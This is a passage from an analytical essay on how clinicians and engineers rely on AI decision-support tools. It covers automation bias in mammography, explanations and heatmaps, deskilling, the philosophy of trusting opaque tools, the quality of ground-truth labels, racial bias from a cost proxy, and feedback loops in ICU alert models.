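| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected the radiologists. They did not read the same mammograms without suggestions, according to Diagnostic Imaging, so harder cases could explain some of the drop from 80% to 20%, though probably not all of it.

These results can be consistent with Agarwal's finding that radiologists give software too little weight, because someone can trust a good program too little on average and still follow it in cases where they shouldn't. The first ten suggestions in Dratsch's study also led the radiologists to believe that the system was reliable. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment in which participants received AI recommendations in words instead of probabilities, also found that they gave the AI too little weight. Its estimates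 suggest that people give the AI more weight the more accurate they believe it to be.

The most worrying recent study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a real product. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without software and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. On 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. So the readers were fairly willing to dismiss a mark, but they were wrongly reassured when the software didn't mark a cancer.

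These results don't show that software makes screening worse overall, because Taib and colleagues deliberately chose many cases that the software got wrong. If a program marked 90% of cancers in practice, a 32-point fall in sensitivity on the other 10% would lower total sensitivity by about 3 points, and a gain of less than 4 points on the marked cancers would offset this. In the MASAI trial, total sensitivity rose. Taib and colleagues' study also had no group that read twice without software, so something other than the software could have contributed to the change they measured.

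Computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of software, shows that the losses can cancel the gains. It marked suspicious spots on mammograms, mostly using image features that engineers had designed, and American clinics adopted it widely. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls it a precedent that AI courses rarely mention. In a 2015 comparison of more than 600,000 mammograms, Constance Lehman and colleagues found that radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 with or without CAD. Their sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it.

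### Anchoring, attention and ignored alerts

One cause is *anchoring*, or sticking to a first impression despite later evidence. Sokol and colleagues name anchoring and jumping to conclusions as the two most common sources of faulty diagnostic reasoning, and they say anchoring seems more common in experts. Most decision-support tools give the doctor a finished conclusion, which can easily become the first impression. The doctor then looks for reasons to agree with it.

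A mark on an image also draws the eye away from the rest. Jessie Gommers, who also led the analysis of MASAI's final results, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms. With the software, they spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This is efficient if the marks are right. The radiologists' sensitivity was 87.2% with the software and 81.7% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant, and reading time barely changed, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). In the British study, readers looked at 0.44 points a second on the cancers the software missed, compared with 0.47 when they read without the software. Pesapane attributes the fall in sensitivity to this, but a 6% change in eye movements seems too small to account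 for losing almost half the detections. The readers probably looked at many of the missed cancers and judged them harmless because nothing was marked.

*Alert fatigue* pushes people the other way, towards ignoring a tool. When a hospital's software raises dozens of sepsis alerts for each real case, staff can sensibly ignore most of them, but those who get into the habit will also ignore some true ones. Alert fatigue has been studied longest in older, rule-based tools. In a 2006 review of studies, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. In a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each extra reminder per visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders that were repeated for the same patient.

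People also misjudge their own confidence and the tool's. A radiologist who is sure that a lung is clear gains little from a program that reports a 40% chance of disease, but may abandon a correct answer because of it. Pesapane adds that doctors may read a score of 87 as an 87% chance of cancer, when the number may only rank cases by how suspicious they look.

### Do explanations help?

Developers often add an explanation to help users tell good advice from bad, but the evidence so far on whether this works is discouraging. For images, the explanation is usually a *saliency map*, a heatmap that colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the result.

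In the best-known test, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Some then saw a model's prediction alone, and others saw it with a heatmap over the chest X-ray. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The table shows how accuracy changed.

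| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps could have exposed the bias, since they highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis. They made little difference, and the small gap between the two columns for the biased models could easily be due to chance.

In two experiments, explaining a tool's advice added little to the effect of the advice itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, intensive-care doctors chose drug and fluid doses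 for written cases. An AI recommendation shifted their doses, but adding an explanation of which patient features had mattered did not shift them further. How useful the doctors said the explanation was had no relation to whether it had influenced them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* concludes that heatmaps can make an error more persuasive. It describes an experiment with six breast radiologists in which researchers secretly altered 30% of the software's advice.

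A heatmap shows where a model found something but not why it matters, so a radiologist can look at the highlighted area and still not know whether to believe the result. Explanations in words might help more. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that generative AI improved people's performance more when it gave explanations, but they treat this as a question for further research because the experiments that included explanations may have differed in other ways. Their 2024 analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, found no significant difference between AI with and without explanations.

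### Testing the remedies

Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the software's output. This should reduce anchoring on the software, but radiologists may anchor on their own first reading instead. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists either record an answer before seeing the AI's output or see the output from the start. Those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Agarwal's experiment also included 35 radiologists who read each case alone before seeing the AI's prediction, and the researchers found no evidence that the order affected diagnostic quality.

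In a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, online participants used an AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Those who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it or ask for it relied less on its wrong suggestions than those who saw the advice with an explanation. But participants liked these designs least, and a busy clinic would probably turn the designs off.

Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, according to the Radiological Society of North America. But the radiologists in Agarwal's study saw probabilities and still combined them badly with their own judgments. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference. A probability for one case is less useful than an error rate for cases like it. A radiologist who knew that a program missed a third of one kind of tumour would have a reason to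 search for that kind herself, but few studies have given professionals such specific information.

Training helps with some errors. In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission, but people still missed just as many events that the aid failed to report. Two-person crews missed as many as people working alone. This fits the British mammogram study, where experienced readers could dismiss wrong marks but did badly when there was no mark. In a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported in 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed written cases with help from ChatGPT. Those given some deliberately wrong advice scored 73%, and those given only correct advice scored 85%, so their general training in AI didn't protect them from the wrong advice. Training on a particular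 tool's known failures might work better, because people would know what to look for.

Agarwal's results suggest hiding output when the program is uncertain, because those predictions did the most harm. A hospital that did this would need to explain that a blank screen means "no advice", not "nothing found", or radiologists could take it as reassurance. Showing more marks would reduce missed cancers but also slow reading. In the British study, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

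Dividing the work between the person and the tool avoids many of these problems, because the person doesn't have to judge the tool's answer on every case. Only three of the 106 experiments in Vaccaro's 2024 analysis gave the person and the AI separate parts of a task, and their average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone was not statistically significant. The 2026 analysis links division of labour to better results, but it can't show that the division caused them. The MASAI trial used a version of this approach, with software selecting which mammograms needed two readers.

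Recent studies have not settled the question for radiology. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of software for three-dimensional mammograms, found no significant improvement when junior or senior radiologists used it. Pesapane cites another study from July 2026 in which software brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Most of these experiments involve doctors. Engineers who use pipe rankings or crack detectors have been studied much less, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to them.

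### Losing the skill

Regular use of a tool may also make people worse at working without it. This loss of skill is called *deskilling*, and the evidence for it in medicine rests largely on one study. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 endoscopists, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. It compares colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, when the centres used it for some patients and not others.

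Before, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%), compared with 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. A commentary in the same journal, quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025), called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

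The study can't support so firm a conclusion, because other changes at the centres between the two periods could have lowered the rate. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to about 1,380 in the second, counting those done with software, so the endoscopists may have been more tired or hurried. Even with the software, they found adenomas in only about 25% of examinations. Randomised trials have found that such software raises the rate, so a rate below the first period's suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too.

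Three months is also a short time for someone who has done 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. Scientific American reports the researchers' explanation that constant exposure to the software can make clinicians less motivated and less focused. If so, their attention might recover within days of removing the software, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning endoscopists to use the software or not for a year, then testing all of them without it, immediately and again a few months later.

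In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots through simulated flights in a Boeing 747 with varying amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they had rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. If the same holds in medicine, endoscopists would still handle the camera well but might become worse at noticing abnormalities, which is what the software helps with.

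### Is reliance the right thing to measure?

Most of these experiments measure whether a person accepted or rejected a tool's answer and whether that was the right choice. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that this is often the wrong way to evaluate a clinical tool. Doctors may accept only part of a recommendation, and which part they follow may depend on how urgent the case is. In practice, the advice may come at a different moment than in the experiment, such as after the doctor has ordered the treatment. The tool's prediction may also address only a small part of the doctor's job. A wrong diagnosis that misleads a doctor in an experiment might lead the same doctor at the bedside to order another test, which might reveal the right diagnosis. Doctors also use tools in ways no designer planned, such as showing an explanation to a patient or using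 it to justify a decision to colleagues.

Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of reliance, but they also want researchers to test tools within realistic work and measure what the doctor is ultimately trying to achieve. Their argument is most convincing for tools such as sepsis alerts, where a doctor who gets a warning can examine the patient, wait an hour or order a test. It also fits pipe rankings, which engineers combine with the cost of a break and the city's plans to resurface the road, so asking whether an engineer "accepted" the ranking would make little sense.

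The argument is weaker for screening. A radiologist reading a mammogram mainly has to decide whether to call the woman back, and if she trusts an unmarked image too much, usually nothing catches the mistake until the next round of screening or until the cancer causes symptoms. The protection a resolution advisory provides depends almost entirely on pilots following it.

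## When is a professional justified in relying on a result they cannot check?

A pilot who follows a resolution advisory has no time to check it. A radiologist has more time, but if a program marks tissue that looks normal to her, a second look may not tell her why. Such a tool is called opaque because its users cannot follow how it reached a particular result. Whether a professional may rely on an opaque tool depends partly on what she takes its output to be.

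### A reading, an opinion or an argument

A nurse who reads 39.2°C off a thermometer doesn't need to know how it works, only that someone has calibrated it and that the patient hasn't just drunk hot tea. A doctor who treats a program's score as a measurement likewise needs a known error rate, a patient like those the makers tested it on, and a sound image. But physics explains why a thermometer works and predicts when it will fail. Nobody has a similar theory for a network trained on X-rays, which may have learned to recognise the hospital where an image was taken instead of signs of disease. A patient's temperature also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, while a sepsis score predicts a label that experts dispute.

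A colleague's opinion is testimony, and philosophers have long disagreed about when a listener may accept it. On a view that goes back to David Hume, the listener needs evidence that this kind of speaker is usually right. On Thomas Reid's view, the listener may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt. Reid relied on people's general tendency to tell the truth, which software doesn't have, so a doctor who regards a program's output as testimony should side with Hume and ask for the program's track record. She should also find out what information the program had and whether it was the same information she used.

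An engineer checking a colleague's hand calculation can follow each step and, if they all hold, accept the conclusion without trusting anyone. Few machine-learned tools can be checked this way. One exception is 2HELPS2B, which Aaron Struck and colleagues published in 2017, a score that estimates a hospital patient's risk of seizures from a brain-wave recording. A machine-learning method chose its six items and the points for each. A total of 0 means a risk of about 5%, and a total of 3 means about 50%. A doctor can add up the points and see which item raised the total, though she still has to trust the data behind the percentages.

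Most clinical software offers nothing like this. Sokol and colleagues think the name "decision support" is misleading, because the support is usually just an explanation attached to a finished prediction. Defenders of opaque tools generally want users to treat the output as a measurement, while critics want reasoning, or at least testimony that a doctor can question.

### The case for reliability

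Defenders of opaque tools can point to drugs that doctors prescribed without knowing how they worked. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain from 1899, but John Vane only showed how it works in 1971. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and researchers still debate its mechanism. Doctors were justified in prescribing both because patients got better.

Good explanations have also misled doctors. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that patients with extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and that certain drugs suppressed the extra beats, so prescribing the drugs seemed obviously sensible. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. Requiring an explanation would not have stopped a doctor from prescribing the drugs before the trial, but requiring trial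 evidence would have.

The argument is weaker in fields with better theories. An engineer can use the depth of the water to calculate its force on a concrete wall, so she has much less reason to accept an unexplained figure for it. But she has no such theory to predict which water main will break next year.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give the case for reliability a philosophical basis. They write about computer simulations, which are opaque to a person who cannot check every step of the computation. No one can do this for most scientific computing, so if justification required it, scientists would not be justified in believing most of their results.

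Their answer adapts the reliabilism of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared this to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. On *computational reliabilism*, as Durán and Formanek call their version, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation produces trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for this:

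1. **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
2. **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they give the same result.
3. **A history of successes and failures** with the techniques used to build the simulation.
4. **Expert knowledge**, which supplies the assumptions and the range of believable results. On its own, this is usually weak evidence.

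Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy provide an example of robustness analysis. One followed individual people, and the other moved groups of people between regions. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though the share of people affected was 5% to 10% higher in the second. This suggests that the predicted timing didn't come from a quirk in either model. But both models started from the same initial conditions, so their agreement could not expose a mistake in those conditions. Similarly, agreement between two networks trained on the same mislabelled scans could not expose the labelling errors.

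Goldman's theory doesn't require the believer to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter. They don't require a researcher to follow the computation, but if she cites a test as evidence of reliability, she must be able to give reasons for trusting the test. Those reasons may rest on other methods that need their own support, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. In medicine and engineering, it can often end with a biopsy or an exposed pipe. Sepsis has no equivalent check, so the case for relying on a sepsis score is weaker even when its published accuracy is high.

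Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply reliabilism to medicine. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses has proved reliable, they argue, staff are justified in believing its dose is right. They are unimpressed by software that explains other software, because someone who accepts a heatmap as an account of what a network did needs a reason to trust the program that drew it, and nobody has followed that program's steps either. They are less clear about the role of transparency. They first present reliabilism as a theory that does not require it, then call transparency necessary but not sufficient and add it to the list of evidence.

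They also point out that doctors answer for their use of MRI scanners without fully understanding them, which shows that the doctor herself doesn't need to understand the machine. But physicists do understand MRI, and hospitals regularly scan an object of known size and content to check that the images are accurate. A hospital could check an opaque tool similarly by running a set of scans with confirmed diagnoses through it every month. Without such checks, the comparison with MRI overstates the case for relying on the tool.

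### Average reliability and the patient in the room

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who worked on the seizure score, argued in 2019 that developers should build models people can read for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasoned that an added explanation must sometimes misdescribe the model, because one that always matched it would make the black box unnecessary. She also denied that readable models have to be less accurate, particularly when the inputs are meaningful items such as age or blood pressure. Durán and Jongsma reply that insisting on readable models may defeat the purpose of having AI, but this assumes the loss of accuracy that Rudin disputes.

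Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a readable model predicted pneumonia deaths slightly better than a random forest, a common opaque method (an AUC of 0.858 against 0.846). The readable model also showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, which makes no medical sense. The pattern arose because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have missed the problem, because those records contain the same pattern.

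The asthma prediction was correct about who dies under the hospitals' usual care, but using it to decide who could safely go home would have been dangerous. A hospital should use a model only for the question it was tested on, as defenders of opaque tools can argue, but someone first has to notice that these are two different questions. Here that was easy because people could read the model.

The asthma case is one form of a more general worry, that a tool's good average accuracy is a poor guide to its reliability for a particular patient. Suppose a program is right on 900 of 1,000 scans (90%). If 100 of those patients have a metal implant, it could be right on 846 of the 900 ordinary scans (94%) but only 54 of the 100 with implants. A doctor whose patient has an implant would be wrong to rely on the 90%. Every patient belongs to many groups, and the tool may have a different error rate in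 each, which philosophers call the *reference class problem*.

A program's average accuracy may not hold for a particular patient. Testing the program on more groups of patients helps, but it can't solve the problem completely, because a group narrow enough to fit the patient exactly contains only that patient. Human experts have the same difficulty, since a surgeon's success rate is also an average, so this is no reason to prefer an unaided doctor in general. The doctor still has to ask whether anything about this patient makes the average misleading, and she can do that without knowing how the program works.

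Even a reliable result doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Doctors who believe the prediction could still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics at once to be safe, while others, also to be safe, would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability can justify the belief but not, by itself, the treatment, which also depends on the doctor's judgement and on what matters to the patient or family. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of their arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, beginning with this gap between believing a result and acting on it.

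### When the expert and the tool disagree

Two doctors who disagree about a scan can compare reasons, and a single question may reveal that one of them overlooked an old injury. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens argued in 2020 that a clinician who disagrees with an opaque tool is in a harder position, because she can't ask why it gave a different answer and may not know whether it is better than she is at this kind of case. They worried that she might follow it against her own judgement to protect herself from blame.

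Doctors are opaque too. They can't always say how they recognised a tumour, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the ones that moved them. But a colleague can be useful without fully explaining her thinking. If she can answer "Did you see the scar from the 2019 operation?", that may be enough to settle the disagreement.

In 2022, Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a rule for doctors who use an AI tool as a second opinion. The doctor goes ahead if its result matches her diagnosis and asks another doctor if it doesn't.

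The rule's value depends on how often the other doctor is right about the disputed cases. In the earlier example, a radiologist and a program disagreed on 20 scans out of 100, and the program alone was right on 90. If a colleague reads the 20 disputed scans and gets 16 right, the total correct rises to 91. Disputed scans are probably harder than average, so 16 may be optimistic. An advantage of the rule is that the colleague reads 20 scans instead of 100 and can explain her view to the first doctor.

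The rule does not catch the five scans that both the radiologist and the program got wrong, because the process ends when they agree and nobody looks at the scans again. It therefore works best when the radiologist and the program tend to make different mistakes.

### How far should a flag move her?

Suppose a clinician thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient is ill. She then learns that a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has flagged the patient. The strength of a flag as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which compares how often the tool flags ill people with how often it flags healthy ones:

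likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9

odds after the flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 9, or 50%. This is correct only if the tool's errors are independent of the clinician's, meaning that it raises no more false alarms among healthy patients who slightly worry her than among healthy patients in general.

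This often isn't true. If a faint shadow made her suspect illness, and the tool responds to the same kind of shadow, it will also flag many of the healthy patients who have one. If it flags 30% of them instead of 10%, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, and she should raise her estimate only to odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. The table shows 1,000 patients whom she would give a 10% chance of illness.

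| | Independent errors | Same shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Healthy patients flagged, out of 900 | 90 | 270 |
| Chance of illness after a flag | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of illness with no flag | 1.2% | 1.6% |

If she orders a biopsy whenever the chance is above 30%, she should order one in the first case but not in the second. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment tended to treat the program's output as independent when it wasn't.

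The maker's sensitivity and specificity describe the tool alone, so they don't show how likely illness is when the tool flags a patient whose risk a clinician had put at about 10%. A hospital could find out by having clinicians record their own estimates before they see the output, then following up the patients to see what share of those flagged in this 10% group turn out to be ill. Around 40 such flags would usually be enough to tell 25% from 50%, which might take one or two hundred patients in the group. Patients whose diagnosis nobody confirms would have to be left out, though, and this could bias the result.

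### Three radiology departments

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a ten-month study of 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital. The researchers observed more than 1,000 diagnoses in three departments, which used machine-learning tools to look for lung cancer and breast cancer and to estimate children's bone age. Radiologists in each department were supposed to reach their own view before opening the tool's result. The result usually differed from theirs, and none of the tools gave a reason.

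Only the chest radiologists regularly used the results. When the software marked a spot they had not noted, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the CT scan, changed the contrast and looked at earlier scans. One radiologist accepted two of three unexpected marks on a scan and rejected the third. Another dismissed two marks as normal parts of the ribs sticking into the picture, and was more confident in his report afterwards. When the software broke down one afternoon, a colleague put her case aside for a while, then reluctantly finished it without the software.

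The breast radiologists usually glanced at the software's marks and dismissed them. Each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes per patient. Many marks pointed to tissue the radiologists had already judged harmless. They also ignored the software when it did not mark a spot that worried them, and one said she could not use a missing mark as a reason to call off a biopsy.

The bone-age radiologists compare an X-ray of a child's hand with a textbook of standard images, one for each year of age. The tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", which is more precise than their own method allows. When they disagreed with it, they could only look at the same X-ray and textbook again, and they rarely changed their minds. Published tests had found that the tool matched radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" in over 95% of cases, so some of the disagreements may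 have been too small to affect the diagnosis. The developers could produce maps of which bones had mattered most to its answer, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference between departments: how far the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could consult. A CT scan contains hundreds of images that a radiologist can view in several ways, while a bone-age test has one image. Three departments are too few to show which of these reasons mattered. The fieldwork also didn't measure patients' outcomes, so it can't show that the chest radiologists made better decisions, and the breast radiologists may have been right to dismiss most of the marks.

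The chest radiologists never learned why the software had marked a spot, but they did find out whether it looked like a nodule, which was enough for the decision they had to make. A result can therefore be opaque and still easy to check. A missing mark is harder to check because it gives the radiologist no place to look. This may partly explain why the British breast readers in Taib's study did so badly on cancers the software had missed.

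### When reliance is justified

The professional first needs evidence that the tool works on cases like this one, checked against findings that don't depend on the tool or its user, such as a biopsy or an inspection of an excavated pipe. The tool also has to do better than she could without it in the time she has. A pilot with 35 seconds to avoid a collision may be justified in relying on TCAS II even though a committee with an hour might make a better decision. When no such evidence exists, as for most questions a doctor might type into a general-purpose AI, she should rely on the answer only as far as she can confirm it elsewhere, for example by looking up the dose.

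The professional also has to look for signs that this case is an exception. An implant, a blurred image or a faulty altitude reading is a reason to doubt the result, but a conflicting opinion may not be. At Überlingen, the controller's instruction to descend gave the Tupolev's crew no evidence that their advisory was wrong, because he didn't know which advisories the two aircraft's systems had coordinated. A doctor's own conflicting opinion is evidence, and its weight depends on her record in cases where she and the tool disagree. If nobody has kept that record, asking a second human reader is a sensible way to settle a serious disagreement.

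Relying on a result requires stronger evidence when an error could do more harm or would be harder to undo. A sepsis alert that is right one time in eight justifies a bedside visit, but not a course of antibiotics for a patient who looks well. A pipe ranking can justify digging at one address before another, since the crew will see the pipe before replacing it. Using the same ranking to decide that a house never needs checking requires much better evidence, because a mistake could go unnoticed for years while the family drinks the water.

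Someone also has to notice when the tool gets worse. A hospital may replace its scanners, its patients may change, or the maker may release a new version, so an error rate from three years ago may no longer hold. A single doctor rarely sees enough cases to detect this. She can reasonably rely on the hospital to monitor the tool, as she relies on it to calibrate the scanner, but only if someone there is doing it. The FDA uses a different test to decide which clinical software to regulate as a device, which depends partly on whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

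## How do the tools change what a profession records as fact?

Hospitals that monitor a tool usually compare its results with their own records. That check works only if the records are right and the tool hasn't influenced them. But developers train tools on professionals' past judgments, including the mistaken ones. Once a tool is in use, it affects which patients doctors treat, which pipes crews dig up and which findings count as disease. These decisions enter the records that people use to judge the tool and train the next one.

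### Where the labels come from

Researchers who study the earth from aircraft and satellites have used the term "ground truth" since the 1960s. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* (2026) quotes a definition of the term as information measured directly at ground level, as opposed to interpretation of data collected from a distance. But in radiology, the ground truth is often another interpretation of the same image.

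Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed 23 managers at a major American hospital for 11 months in 2019 as they evaluated machine-learning tools for radiology. The managers were physicians, most of whom still read scans. They chose five tools with high published accuracy and tested each against labels that the hospital's own experts produced.

| Tool | Published accuracy | Developer's labels | Hospital's labels |
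|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | AUC 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Chest X-ray triage | AUC 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | Four radiologists | Consensus of two radiologists |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 (a similar measure) | One of four experts, with a specialist's corrections | One senior specialist |
| Mammograms | AUC 0.93 | Biopsies | One radiologist, in most cases |
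| Breast ultrasound | AUC 0.88 | Biopsy or a year's follow-up | One radiologist, in most cases |

All five tools did badly in the hospital's tests. The brain tumour tool included parts of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. The managers then looked more closely at the labels, including their own. When they put one of the hospital's tumour outlines on a screen, they found it patchy and could not agree on how to improve it. The radiologists who assessed bone age had learned to use different atlases.

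The hospital's labels for the two breast tools were weaker than the developers', so a poor result could mean that either the tool or the hospital's radiologist was wrong. The managers also learned that the radiologists in the mammogram tool's published study had not looked at patients' earlier mammograms, which radiologists always do in practice. Lebovitz and colleagues treat these radiologists as the source of the labels, but they also list biopsies as the tool's ground truth. The radiologists may instead have been the ones the tool outperformed, in which case the study made radiologists look worse than they are.

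Mistakes in the labels limit what any accuracy figure can show. Suppose a panel of experts labels 90 of 100 scans correctly, and a tool agrees with the panel on 95. If the panel was wrong on all five scans where they disagree, the tool is right on 95. If the tool repeats all ten of the panel's mistakes and adds five of its own, it is right on only 85. A perfect tool would score lower than 95 in this test because it would agree with the panel on only 90 scans.

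The hospital continued with the bone-age, brain tumour and chest tools but was undecided about the breast tools. For bone age and brain tumours, managers were willing to accept some errors because the existing methods were so unreliable. This is reasonable, but it means the hospital went ahead where it was least able to tell whether a tool was right. The bone-age tool enters its estimate in the radiologist's report. If the radiologist doesn't change it, the estimate becomes the hospital's record of the child's bone age, and a developer could later use it as a label.

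### Cost in place of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the program referred other patients above the 55th to their doctor, who decided whether to enrol them.

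The developers wanted to find the patients who most needed care, but they trained the program to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. Sicker patients usually cost more, and insurers have detailed spending records. By this measure, the program treated Black and White patients alike. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

At the 97th percentile of the program's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients because they received less care. The program did not use race as an input, but it predicted spending accurately, so it gave lower scores to patients the health system spent less on.

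Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same kinds of input to predict different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. That is well below 46.5%, probably because the model had to predict patients' illnesses, while the simulation used the illnesses they actually had.

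The program's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the label to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors could have corrected the program's choices but did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

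### Alerts that prevent what they predict

Even a tool with perfect labels can make the records misleading once doctors act on its output. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns that a patient with sepsis is about to develop dangerously low blood pressure. A doctor gives fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure stays at a safe level. The warning then looks like a false alarm in the records.

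Suppose the tool flags 100 of 1,000 patients. The invented figures below compare a period when doctors could not see the alerts with one when they acted on them and prevented 40 cases through treatment.

| | Alerts hidden | Doctors act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients whose blood pressure drops | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients whose blood pressure drops | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
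| Positive predictive value | 50% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 71% | 33% |

The tool has helped 40 people, but it now scores much worse on the usual measures. If the developer retrains it on the new records, it will estimate a 10% risk for patients like those in the flagged group. If the alert threshold is 20%, the new version won't flag them, doctors won't treat them early, and about 50 will again deteriorate.

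In a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Tools can also affect each other's data. A new model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the hospital had already been using a model for kidney injury.

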